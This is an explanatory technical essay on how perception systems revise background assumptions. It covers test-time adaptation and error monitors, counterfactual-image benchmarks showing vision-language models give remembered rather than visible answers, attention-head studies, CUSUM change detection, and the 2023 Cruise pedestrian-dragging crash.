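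The bet also controls the adaptation. When ε is zero, POEM leaves the network as it is. When ε is 1 and a prediction's entropy lies at the 90th percentile of the recorded values, the target is about the 86th percentile. The updates are meant to make the entropies resemble the original ones again, whereas Tent always pushes them towards zero.

Adapting less often also saves time. *When to Adapt* (2026) describes a test on a four-legged Spot robot's computer, in which a shift detector controlled when the program loaded and merged new weights for labelling the scene. The system processed 4.2 frames per second, 3.2 times as many as when it adapted on every frame. The speed-up doesn't show that the labels were better, and a detector can miss a shift.

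### Estimating the error without labels

An entropy test detects changes in the network's certainty, but certainty can change without the network making more mistakes. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that instead estimates the error rate and raises an alarm when engineers should take the network out of service.

The monitor uses a set of labelled images from the original conditions, 1,000 in Schirmer and colleagues' experiments, to choose the uncertainty threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones. It then counts how many new predictions exceed the threshold. Suppose it flags 30% of the new images, and that flagged but correct answers made up 8% of the labelled set. The monitor subtracts 8% from 30% and estimates that at least 22% of the new answers are wrong. If the original error was 12% and the engineers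 allow 5 points more, the limit is 17%, so the monitor raises an alarm. The full method adds margins for chance, so that the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, which was 20% in the experiments.

After each update, the monitor runs the changed network on the labelled images to set a new threshold. This is necessary because Tent lowers the uncertainty of all predictions, right or wrong. Resetting the threshold also lets the monitor detect a collapsed network, whose predictions all have low uncertainty. Such a network misclassifies nearly all the labelled images, so the best threshold flags nearly every prediction.

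In experiments, the monitor raised no alarm on unchanged images and raised one within 25 batches under severe noise. It also detected a network that had been deliberately driven to collapse. For methods that adapt only the last layer, the monitor failed when it used uncertainty, but it worked when it instead measured how far an image lies from the typical member of its class.

The guarantee depends on an assumption that nobody can check without labels from the new conditions. In the example, the share of new images with flagged but correct answers must not exceed 8% by more than the share with wrong answers that the monitor misses. The guarantee also assumes that the images are independent, but consecutive video frames are not. Schirmer and colleagues warn that the alarm may still come too late where a late alarm does much more harm than a false one.

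### Driving and robot data

In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave driving networks a better signal to learn from than their own certainty. Their program compares where the network predicted the car would be with where the position sensors now place it. In a tracking filter, this difference is called the innovation. The program adjusts a few normalisation parameters to reduce both this difference and the entropy of the object detections. It limits how far the parameters can move from their recent average, and discards any update that would not have improved the prediction of the car's position.

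They tested this on recorded drives with heavy noise added to the camera images. The table shows the results for UniAD, one of six driving networks. The path error is the average distance between the planned and recorded paths up to three seconds ahead, and the collision rate is calculated from the planned paths.

| UniAD | Path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images, no adaptation | 0.94 m | 0.29% |
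| Noisy images, no adaptation | 1.38 m | 0.95% |
| Noisy, adapted by entropy only | 1.37 m | 0.83% |
| Noisy, adapted by motion only | 1.29 m | 0.99% |
| Noisy, adapted by both | 1.25 m | 0.72% |
| Noisy, adapted by both, keeping bad updates | 1.28 m | 0.96% |

Learning from motion alone improved the path but slightly increased collisions, and learning from entropy alone hardly changed the path. With both signals, UniAD still had two and a half times as many collisions as on clean images. With the same signals, Tent's update rule reached a collision rate of 0.88% and EATA's reached 0.74%, so EATA's selection of images did nearly as well as the new safeguards on collisions, but not on path error.

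Across the six networks, adaptation recovered an average of 36% of the path accuracy lost to noise. One network had lost only 2 centimetres and recovered almost all of it, which raised the average. The other five recovered about 25%.

The motion signal is probably more useful on recorded drives than it would be on the road. The network's plans did not control the recorded car, so the car's position was independent evidence of where a car should go. If the network were driving, the car would follow its plans, and even a bad plan would match the car's motion. Fang and colleagues also show a simulated drive with the network in control. The car collided with a vehicle cutting in when the network did not adapt, and finished the route when it did. This is only one pair of runs, so it is weak evidence that the signal still works when the network is driving.

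Robots have the same difficulty. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (2026) considers robots that must adapt to new friction, loads or terrain without rewards or labels. Their actions determine what they observe next, so a bad update can also spoil the data for later updates.

Updating a network also takes time. Updating UniAD took 47 milliseconds per frame on a data-centre processor, and a car at 65 mph travels 1.4 metres in that time. *Tempora* (2026) evaluates nine adaptation methods under time limits, because a more accurate answer may be less useful if it arrives late.

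### What the update has revised

After adapting to fog, the network has new values for μ, σ, γ and β, but none of them represents fog. A dirty lens could lead to much the same values, so the rest of the system may not be able to tell from them whether to slow down for fog or clean the lens. The multiple-model filter, by contrast, gives each of its explanations a probability that the rest of the system can use.

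Identifying the cause of a change in the input may not matter for accuracy alone, since new statistics removed more than half of the errors on CIFAR-10-C without doing so. But the network has no record of why it changed. If it adapted to fog, its γ and β stay as they are after the fog clears, until further updates change them or a reset restores the old ones. Pollock's program OSCAR, by contrast, restored the conclusion it had withdrawn when it learned that the red light had gone.

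Adaptation also does not enlarge the network's hypothesis space. If a network has classes only for cars and bicycles, lowering the entropy of its predictions about a pedestrian means it assigns a higher probability to one of those two classes.

In the room with the floor lamp, neither step would help. The statistics would be the same as under overhead light, and the entropy step would make the system more confident in its wrong answers. For example, raising its confidence from 0.95 to 0.99 would lower the entropy from 0.20 to 0.06 nats. A robot that stops and asks for help whenever its confidence is below 0.97 would have stopped at every patch in the room before the update, but would no longer stop after it.

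## Vision-language models that answer from knowledge instead of the image

Test-time adaptation corrects a network by changing its parameters. A vision-language model also takes text as input, so a user can correct it more simply, with a written instruction. For example, the user could write that the picture may be unusual. If the model used this information, it would stop relying on a false assumption without any change to its parameters.

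Researchers test this with counterfactual images, such as a picture of a five-legged dog, altered to contradict what is usually true of their subject.

### What a five-legged dog can reveal

A model can correctly say that a dog in an ordinary photograph has four legs either by counting them or by recognising a dog and recalling that dogs have four. Suppose a model counts correctly in a share g of pictures and gives the usual number for the rest. It scores 100% on ordinary pictures even if g is zero, but its score is g on pictures altered to show a different number of legs.

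The wrong answers also help distinguish a model that miscounts the legs in the image from one that relies on recall. Miscounting should sometimes produce "three" or "six", whereas recall will produce "four" nearly every time.

Such a model can output "five" as easily as "four", so the right answer is already in its hypothesis space. Its assumption is a strong preference that evidence should be able to overturn, like the bump-and-dent system's prior that light comes from above.

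### Five models in 2025

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all released in early 2025. On 66 unaltered pictures, all five models identified every subject and answered every counting question correctly. On the main test, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the wrong answer that Vo and colleagues had predicted.

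| Pictures | Typical change | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | A fifth leg on a puma | 2% |
| Logos | A fourth stripe on an Adidas-like shoe | 6% |
| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9% |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 26% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2% |
| Optical illusions | Two circles that are usually equal made unequal | 51% |
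| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22% |

The figure for illusions is higher because half of those pictures were unaltered. The models were right on 78% of the original illusions and 24% of the altered ones. Counting only the altered illusions would lower the overall average to about 13%.

Vo and colleagues invented the patterned grids, so the models could not have memorised them. Even so, 43% of the answers gave the number that the surrounding cells suggested. The models therefore tend to assume that one part of a picture resembles its neighbours, in addition to assuming facts about animals and brands.

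The models' consistency and stated confidence gave almost no indication that their answers were wrong. Vo and colleagues ran the test five times with o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7. On average, each model repeated its most common answer to a question 93% of the time and stated a confidence of 91%, but it was right only about 18% of the time. A system that referred questions to a person when the model's stated confidence was low would rarely have referred any.

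Some of these questions are hard for reasons unrelated to prior knowledge. Counting the lines on a Go board takes patience, and people working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%. Molmo-7B-D and Moondream-2B, two small models trained to count, averaged 36%, compared with 17% for the larger general models. The larger models' low score therefore reflects both reliance on recall and weak counting.

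### Sixteen models in 2026

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, tried to separate the two problems by keeping most counts small. They used an image generator to make 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in the number of one part. For example, a car might have four wheels in one picture and six in the other. They checked every pair by hand and gave each question four possible answers.

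| | Ordinary pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

When the models erred on altered pictures, they chose the usual number 77% of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong options would have produced it in only a third of errors. When the models had to supply a number without options, their accuracy was 46.8%, and about three quarters of their errors were still the usual number.

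These scores date from about September 2026. Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, was the most accurate model on ordinary pictures but slightly below average on altered ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, from July 2026, also did worse on altered pictures than the best models with publicly available weights, Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%). Alzahrani and colleagues switched reasoning off for this comparison, so the models may be able to score higher.

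The rise from 17% in 2025 to 49.5% in 2026 doesn't measure progress, because the questions differ. The models in *CounterCount* were right on 78% of altered flags, compared with 9% for the models that Vo and colleagues tested. But *CounterCount* includes changes such as a second red circle on the Japanese flag, which is much easier to spot than an extra stripe among many. Vo and colleagues also tested the later models GPT-5 and Grok 4 on their own questions, and these did similarly poorly.

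It is also unclear whether larger models do better. In *CounterCount*, accuracy on altered pictures rose with model size in every family except Gemma 3. But Vo and colleagues found that larger models in the Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL families tended to do worse and gave the expected wrong answer about 1.26 times as often as smaller ones.

### How fair the test is

The human score of 97.5% probably overstates how well one person would do, because Alzahrani and colleagues took the majority answer of 25 people for each picture. If each person were right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. Participants also had to pass a trial with ten pictures, six of them altered, so they knew the pictures could be strange. But they needed at least 87.5% accuracy to pass, so a typical participant was probably still much better than the models.

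The models were right on 91.6% of the ordinary pictures in *CounterCount*, which are also synthetic, so the use of synthetic pictures probably does not explain their errors on the altered ones. Editing may have left traces in the altered pictures, but this cannot explain all the results, because the models also did badly on the flags, chess pieces and game boards that Vo and colleagues drew with code. Photographs of real three-legged dogs would be a useful test, though it would be hard to find a matching photograph of each dog with four legs.

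Models gave the usual number for 64 to 67% of pictures with a part removed, but for only 22 to 36% of those with a part added. When a part has been removed, it is debatable whether the usual number is wrong. "How many legs does this gecko have?" is a question about the gecko, and in a real photograph a leg that isn't visible is usually behind something, so "four" is often correct when only three legs are visible. Alzahrani and colleagues checked that the altered area was in full view, and people gave the visible number, but a model might still treat a missing leg as hidden. This wouldn't explain why a model gives the usual number when a leg has been added.

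### What a warning should do

Giving the usual answer can also be sensible when the model sometimes misperceives images. Suppose one animal in 1,000 has lost a leg, and a vision system mistakes three legs for four, or four for three, in 5% of pictures. The table shows how likely an animal is to have three legs when the system counts three.

| Share of pictures with three-legged animals | Probability of three legs after counting three |
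|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% |

In ordinary use, the system should answer "four" even though it counted three, because a miscount is much more common than a missing leg. After a warning that some pictures are altered, it should answer "three", even if it assumes that only one picture in ten is altered.

Alzahrani and colleagues gave the models such a warning and told them to count only what they saw. Average accuracy on altered pictures rose from 49.5% to 53.8%, closing about a tenth of the gap between the models and people. The warning had little effect on ordinary pictures. People scored 97.8% with it and 97.5% without it.

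The gain may be small because the models continued to rely on the usual number, or because they count too poorly for a different prior to help much. In the example, a system that miscounted 40% of the time would still answer "four" after a warning that one picture in ten was altered. The average result can't distinguish between these explanations.

Vo and colleagues' instructions had even less effect. Telling the models not to assume anything from prior knowledge raised accuracy by 1.9 points, and asking them to double-check their answers raised it by 2.7. Vo and colleagues also showed models a four-legged and a five-legged animal, each with a correct label, but this did not help, and some reasoning models questioned the labels. The bump-and-dent system would likewise attribute the conflict to an error in its touch sensor if it treated light from above as certain.

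### Reasoning before answering

Many newer models can write out intermediate steps before they answer. Alzahrani and colleagues turned this on for four models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. Accuracy on altered pictures rose by an average of 3.8 points on multiple-choice questions and 4.6 points on questions without answer options. They ran each model only once, and a model's answers vary by chance, so the result for any one model is uncertain.

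In the 2025 tests, reasoning helped more with some pictures than with others. All three reasoning models answered more than 26% of the questions about chess pieces correctly, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which answered without reasoning, stayed below 10%. The reasoning models scored below 1% on altered animals, where GPT-4.1 did best with 9.5%.

Vo and colleagues also compared answers by the amount of reasoning that preceded them. On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as reasoning grew longer and then declined, although the models gave the expected wrong answer less and less often. This shows that a model can abandon the expected answer without finding the right one. The longer reasoning may not have caused the decline, since a model may reason for longer on harder questions and get those wrong anyway.

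Models also don't always use this ability. The model o3 answered 36% of the questions without intermediate reasoning, which Vo and colleagues attribute to overconfidence.

### Hiding the subject

If recognising a dog leads the model to answer "four", making the dog harder to recognise should help. Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which raised accuracy by 4.3 points. The subject was often still recognisable, because the parts left unblurred, such as a bird's legs, can be enough to identify it.

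Vo and colleagues removed more of each picture, for example by cropping animals to their legs and redrawing flags without their usual surroundings. The five models' average accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, and the share of answers that matched the predicted wrong answer fell from 76% to 35%. The models could therefore count these things to some extent, but they used that ability much less when the whole subject was in view.

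The two studies differ on whether a name has the same effect as a familiar picture. Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name at the top of each picture, and accuracy fell by 4.5 points. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced names in the question with general words, such as "animal" for "parrot", and accuracy hardly changed. Perhaps naming a parrot in the question adds little once the model has recognised one in the picture. But the studies tested different models, and text inside a picture may affect a model differently from text in a question.

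### Crops and zooms

A vision-language model can get an enlarged view of part of an image, much as a robot that doubts what it sees can move closer. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps. Its benchmark, PriVE-Bench, has 1,469 altered images in five groups: missing parts, changed counts, fashion items, common objects and brain scans. Each image comes with a crop and a zoom panel showing the relevant area.

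The table gives each model's accuracy on altered images without help, then the change, in percentage points, with whichever view gave higher accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy without help | Better view | Change in accuracy | Change in usual answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.7% | Crop | +4.5 | −4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.6% | Zoom | +11.8 | −10.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 31.6% | Zoom | −1.4 | +1.2 |
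| Qwen3-VL-32B | 40.3% | Crop | −2.2 | +2.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 27.5% | Zoom | +0.5 | −5.8 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 37.5% | Crop | −5.7 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 39.7% | Zoom | −5.2 | +6.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 30.5% | Zoom | −0.7 | +2.8 |

Crops and zooms clearly helped the two closed models, but five of the six open models became less accurate even with whichever of the two worked better for them. Averaged over all eight models, crops lowered accuracy by 0.9 points and zooms by 0.2. Sun and colleagues published these scores in July 2026, but both closed models were from 2025, so the scores don't show how well closed models from 2026 use such views.

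InternVL3.5-38B gave the usual answer less often with a crop, but it also gave fewer correct answers. Instead, its share of unclear, evasive or unrelated answers rose by 8.5 points. Admitting uncertainty could be an improvement if it led the model to ask for help, but the figures don't separate honest uncertainty from confusion.

The effect also depended on the task. Crops raised accuracy by 4.4 points on common objects, and zooms raised it by 5.3 points on brain scans. For counting parts, even the better of the two views lowered accuracy by 3.1 points.

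This seems to conflict with the large gain that Vo and colleagues found from removing backgrounds. One likely reason is that Sun and colleagues reminded the models of the usual fact, such as how many humps camels have, before asking each question. Cropping a picture can hide most of the camel, but the reminder remains in the prompt. The test therefore measures how well a model resists a stated assumption, which is harder than what many ordinary uses require.

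Seven of the eight models were more accurate when Sun and colleagues showed them the original and altered images together, without saying which was which. GPT-5's accuracy rose by 7.8 points, while Gemma-3-12B's fell by 8 points. In practice, a picture of the ordinary version is rarely available for comparison.

In these tests, someone had also located the important area in advance. A model working alone must first decide to look more closely, which is difficult if it is already confident. When Vo and colleagues let o4-mini crop and zoom, it used these tools on only 30% of the questions, and its accuracy rose by just 1.9 points.

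### Where the two answers come from

Most vision-language models consist of a vision encoder, which turns a picture into a list of vectors, and a language model, which processes those vectors and the words of the question as one sequence. Each layer of the language model has several attention heads, which move information between positions in the sequence, and an MLP block, which transforms the information at each position separately. Two groups of researchers have tried to find out which of these components carry the answer shown in the picture and which carry the answer the model learned in training.

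In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave models unfinished sentences, each with a picture that contradicted the usual ending. Without a picture, LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave "moon" a 78% probability of completing "The wolf is howling at the". With a picture of a wolf howling at the sun, it gave "moon" 17% and "sun" 26%. Over 436 such examples, the model favored the usual ending only 27% of the time.

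Ortu and colleagues converted each component's output directly into scores for possible next words. In LLaVA-NeXT, the attention heads taken together tended to favour the visible ending, while the MLP blocks tended to favour the remembered one. A few individual heads, mostly in the last layers, strongly favoured one ending or the other. The 20 heads that most favoured the visible ending directed about 60% of their attention to the image, compared with 28% for the 20 that most favoured the remembered one.

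They then weakened the first group of heads' attention to the picture and strengthened the second group's attention to the text. This raised the share of remembered endings from 27% to 74%, and the opposite change lowered it to 16%. The same intervention on 100 random heads had little effect. In the other model, Gemma 3, the share could reach 83%, from a baseline the paper gives as 24% in one place and 18% in another.

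*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry. When asked for the object's colour in the picture, the models nearly always gave the visible colour. When asked what colour a strawberry usually is, they were right only 18 to 56% of the time, because they often gave the colour in the picture. This error is the reverse of the one with the five-legged dog.

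Lietzow and colleagues looked for the components responsible by running each model on the same picture with both questions, copying one component's output from one run into the other, and checking whether the answer changed. Between 2.5% and 4.8% of the attention heads had a strong effect, most of them in the second half of the network. When the researchers zeroed the output of the heads that promoted the switch to remembered answers, 68 to 96% of the remembered answers changed, but only 0.8 to 7.5% of the visible ones did. They concluded that these models answer from the picture by default and give a remembered answer only when a few heads override that default.

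These percentages cover only pictures for which a model had answered both questions correctly. In another check, Lietzow and colleagues looked for heads by keeping the question the same and changing the picture. Removing those heads changed up to 41% of the visible answers, so these answers also depend partly on particular heads. The pattern held in a test on stranger scenes, such as a snowplough clearing sand, but that test used only 17 to 33 pictures per model.

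### How far the two studies agree

Both studies found that a small number of heads, mostly late in the network, strongly influence which answer the model gives. Their findings differ more on the MLP blocks. Ortu and colleagues found that these blocks favoured the remembered answer in LLaVA-NeXT. In a version of the same model, Lietzow and colleagues found no MLP block that promoted the switch to a remembered answer, and removing the blocks they did single out changed at most 24% of remembered answers.

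Both findings could be right, because the methods measure different things. A component's output can favour an answer even if the model would give that answer without the component. Lietzow and colleagues suggest that the MLP blocks strengthen a remembered fact after the attention heads have selected it.

Neither study explains why a model reports a blue strawberry correctly but overlooks a dog's fifth leg. It may matter that colour covers the whole strawberry while the leg is a small part of the picture, but neither group tested this. Lietzow and colleagues cite work by Nooralahzadeh and others (2026) on models that answer from knowledge when asked about a picture. All the models in the two studies had 12 billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones may work differently.

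The interventions also cannot be used as a fix as they stand. Removing the heads that support remembered answers would make it harder for a model shown a blue strawberry to answer a question about what colour strawberries usually are. In an experiment, an engineer can choose the right adjustment because they know which answer the question requires.

### Whether the correct count is in the network

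When a vision-language model miscounts the legs of a five-legged animal, its vision encoder may not have captured the extra leg, or the model may not have used that information. To test this, Vo and colleagues examined LLaVA-OneVision, a small model whose vision encoder they could study separately. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish four-legged from five-legged animals using the encoder's output for 5,598 pictures of mammals. On 696 other pictures, the classifier was right 95.26% of the time. The complete model was right 49.71% of the time and answered "four" for 99.43% of the pictures.

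This shows that something in the encoder's output distinguishes the two kinds of picture, but it may not be the number of legs. If Vo and colleagues made the five-legged animals by editing, as in their main test, the classifier might have learned to recognise traces of the edit. When they cropped the pictures to the legs, the model answered "four" for fewer of them (78%), but its accuracy fell to 42%. So the encoder's output may have contained the number of legs, but reducing the model's preference for "four" did not enable it to count them.

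Alzahrani and colleagues found that in Qwen3-VL-8B, the parts to be counted received 35% more attention when the model answered correctly than when it was wrong. In Gemma-3-4B, they received 20% more. This correlation doesn't establish that more attention causes correct answers, because attention and accuracy could both be higher for pictures in which the parts are easy to see.

They therefore increased the attention to the legs directly. An attention head weights each position in proportion to exp(z), where z is that position's score. Adding log(3) to the score of every position that shows the legs triples their weight before the head rescales the total to 100%. If the legs had received 10% of a head's attention, they would now receive 0.3 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 25%.

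Strengthening this kind of attention raised accuracy on altered pictures in all 14 models whose internals Alzahrani and colleagues could access, by an average of 3.3 points. The models received the same pictures with and without the intervention, so they must already have had some useful information that they had not used. But the 3.3-point average uses the best of 12 settings for each model, and the method needed a person to mark the correct area. A stronger intervention might correct more errors, since this one affected at most 10% of the attention heads, but the remaining errors might also have another cause.

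## When revision makes an agent less reliable

Warning a vision-language model that a picture may be altered does little harm on ordinary pictures, but other revisions can do more harm. If driving software wrongly classifies a clear day as too foggy for its cameras and relies on radar alone, it loses useful camera data. Background assumptions are usually true, so an agent has far more opportunities to abandon a true one than to correct a false one.

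### Errors over 100,000 scenes

Suppose an agent handles 100,000 scenes, and one of its assumptions fails in 100 of them. Without revision, the agent is wrong in 1% of scenes where the assumption holds and 80% of scenes where it fails. A detector catches 95% of the failures and raises a false alarm in 1% of the scenes where the assumption holds. After each alarm, the agent revises the assumption for that scene only. Among the revised scenes, the error rate drops to 20% where the assumption had failed but rises to 10% where it held.

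| Scenes | Number | Errors without revision | Errors with revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption false, alarm | 95 | 76 | 19 |
| Assumption false, no alarm | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Assumption true, alarm | 999 | 10 | 100 |
| Assumption true, no alarm | 98,901 | 989 | 989 |
| **Total** | **100,000** | **1,079** | **1,112** |

The detector and the revision both look good on their own, but using them together adds a net 33 errors. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 9%, are correct. Revising prevents 57 errors in the scenes with correct alarms and causes 90 in the scenes with false alarms. Even if the detector caught every failure, revising would prevent only 60 errors.

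Reducing false alarms helps much more. At a rate of 0.1%, they cause only about 9 extra errors, and the total falls to about 1,031. To find the break-even rate f, set the errors prevented equal to the errors caused:

95 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 99,900 × f × (0.10 − 0.01)

This gives f = 57 / 8,991, or about 0.63%. If the assumption failed ten times as often, the break-even rate would be about 6.4%, so the same detector could be harmful in a sunny city and useful in a foggy one.

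The total weights all errors equally. If errors made when the assumption had failed were at least 1.6 times as harmful as errors made when it held, revising would be worthwhile even with 1% false alarms. The difference in harm may well be that large for a car that would fail to detect a pedestrian without revising.

The example also assumes that each revision lasts for only one scene. An agent that revised at its first alarm and never changed back would make about 10,010 errors in the next 100,000 scenes, more than nine times as many as an agent that never revised. The weight changes in test-time adaptation do last, which is how some networks collapsed over long runs.

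An agent could wait for a second check to agree before revising. If the second check had the same error rates as the first and their mistakes were independent, the total would fall to about 1,026. It would fall less if both checks depended on the same dirty camera.

### Waiting for more evidence

Another way to avoid false alarms is to collect several readings before deciding, but then the agent continues to use a false assumption in the meantime. The standard method for managing this trade is the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It keeps a running score W, which starts at zero and changes with each reading x:

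new W = max(0, old W + log [f₁(x) / f₀(x)])

Here f₀(x) is the probability density of the reading if nothing has changed, and f₁(x) is its density after the change. The program raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. The logarithm is negative on average before the change, which keeps W near zero, and positive on average afterwards, which makes W rise. Without the floor at zero, W would fall far below zero during a long normal period and would have to rise all the way back before the program could raise an alarm.

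Suppose a robot checks its distance sensor against a wall whose position it knows. The readings have a standard deviation of 1 metre, and a knock would make every later reading 1 metre too long. If x is now the error in a reading, the logarithm is x − 0.5. Errors of 0.3, −0.8, 1.4, 0.9 and 1.7 metres would give scores of 0, 0, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.5. The table gives approximate averages for three thresholds.

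| Threshold | Readings before a false alarm | Readings needed to detect the knock |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 | 6 |
| 5 | 940 | 10 |
| 8 | 19,000 | 16 |

Adding up evidence across readings works much better than testing each reading separately. A single-reading test with one false alarm per 940 readings would take about 52 readings on average to detect the knock.

Smaller changes are harder to detect. In *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) give an example in which the average shifts by only a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 readings. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the shift 60 readings later. A threshold of 1 would have been faster, but it produced a false alarm at reading 112.

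They also give a general rule for the delay. If α is the false-alarm rate and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the readings after the change from those before it, the average delay for rare false alarms is roughly

|log α| / D

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 4.6 readings to the delay for the knocked sensor, where D is 0.5, and about 460 for the shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, where D is 0.005.

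No method removes this trade-off. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an account of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that for a fixed average time to a false alarm, no procedure has the shortest expected delay for every moment of change. Lorden therefore judged procedures by their worst-case delay, and proved that CUSUM's comes close to the shortest possible as false alarms become rare.

The right threshold depends on what the agent does after an alarm. Suppose the 100 failures in the first example come in one unbroken stretch, each scene provides a reading like those from the wall, and the agent takes 20 scenes to notice and undo a mistaken revision. Each false alarm then causes 1.8 extra errors. With a threshold of 5, about 106 false alarms raise the total to about 1,216 errors. Increasing the threshold to 8 cuts the false alarms to about five and the total to about 1,038 errors, although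 the agent takes six scenes longer to react.

CUSUM has its own background assumptions, because someone has to choose f₁. If the knock added only 0.25 metres, the program with a threshold of 5 would take about 140 readings to detect it instead of 10. If the knock made the readings too short, the score would almost never rise, and the robot would need a second score to detect changes in that direction. *Quickest Change Detection with Mismatched Post-Change Models* (2016) studies the procedure when f₁ is wrong.

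Engineers can at least calculate the trade-off between false alarms and detection delay before they deploy a system. Prathapan, a research fellow at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), presented a tool that does this for medical AI. The user enters an acceptable false-alarm rate, and the tool calculates CUSUM settings and estimates how long a given drop in performance would go undetected.

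### Handing over instead of revising

An agent that doubts an assumption can use a fallback, such as passing the scene to a person, instead of replacing the assumption. In the first example, if the person is wrong 2% of the time, the total falls to about 1,015 errors, even with 1% false alarms. A fallback can therefore work with a detector that is too unreliable for revision. The agent also doesn't need to know what the correct assumption would be.

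But the agent would hand over 1,094 scenes, and nothing would be wrong in 999 of them. A person who has answered ten pointless requests for every useful one may stop looking carefully. If the person's error rate on these scenes rose above about 7.9%, the agent would do better to ignore its detector. The operator in Tempe, who was a fallback of this kind, was not watching the road.

Stopping the car avoids the need for an attentive person, but a sudden stop isn't safe either unless whatever is behind the car can stop too. *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024) summarises a Cruise recall of 1,194 driving systems that might brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind, which could increase the risk of a crash.

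### San Francisco, October 2023: the wrong fallback

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then pulled forward and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

In January 2024, Cruise filed two commissioned reports with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash, and the car's systems had worked as Cruise designed them.

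After such a collision, the software was supposed to make an emergency stop and stay there if the impact was frontal, or move to the edge of the outermost lane, away from traffic, if the impact was on the side, which it treated as less severe. It located the impact from the object's tracked position just before the collision. But the pedestrian was lying so close to the car that its lidar detected only her raised leg, and the software wrongly placed her at the side.

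A second false assumption then made the car move. It was already in the outermost lane, so it could have stayed where it was even after a side impact. But the edge of the lane was mislabelled in the car's map, so the software still made it pull over. Both errors were needed to cause the dragging.

The software allowed for uncertainty about what it had hit by treating every object that wasn't a vehicle as a person after a collision. Its intermittent failure to classify her as a pedestrian therefore made no difference at this stage. It apparently had no equally cautious rule for when it was unsure where the person was. If dragging someone is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane, a car should pull over only when the chance that someone is in front of or under it is below about 0.1%.

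During the manoeuvre, the car continued to receive evidence that something was wrong. A side camera had the pedestrian's legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. A wheel also slipped because her body resisted the car's motion. About four seconds after the car started moving again, the mismatch between wheel speeds put it into a "degraded state" and made it stop.

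Cruise had designed this check to catch faults in the car, and it worked here without identifying the cause. Without it, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet (Koopman, 2024, *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*). A general check on whether the car is moving as expected can therefore limit the harm from a mistake its designers did not foresee. In this crash, the check still took several seconds to work, because the mismatch between expected and actual motion had to build up first.

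The car was trying to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that the term means only a stable stopped condition, which isn't necessarily the least risky option. He argues that the car should have waited for a remote operator before moving. Operators connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over.

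*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) makes the same recommendation, and adds that a safety driver in the car could also have prevented the dragging. Waiting can block traffic, and stalled robotaxis had already drawn heavy criticism for blocking streets in San Francisco. Koopman suggests that this pressure may have influenced Cruise's design. However, a short wait after a collision seems a minor disruption, and it would have prevented the dragging if the operator had recognised what had happened.

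Koopman advises readers to assume that both commissioned reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. He and Exponent also give different impressions of whether the first impact was avoidable. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. But it also calculated that the car could have avoided her by braking as soon as she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. The car sent its first braking command about half a second after she landed.

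Cruise's engineers later changed the rule for pulling over after a collision. The company recalled 950 vehicles and told NHTSA that, with the update, the car would have stayed stationary. Cruise first installed the update in its supervised test fleet, according to a company statement in Autonomous Vehicle International. Cruise never returned to driverless service, so there is no record of how the update performs on public roads without a person in the car.

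### Approving a system that changes

A test is evidence about the version tested. To show with 95% confidence that a system makes a serious error in fewer than one scene in 100,000, engineers need about 300,000 independent test scenes without such an error. If the system then changes its own weights every 1,000 scenes, it replaces the tested version after the first 1,000, and no later version lasts long enough for an equally demanding test.

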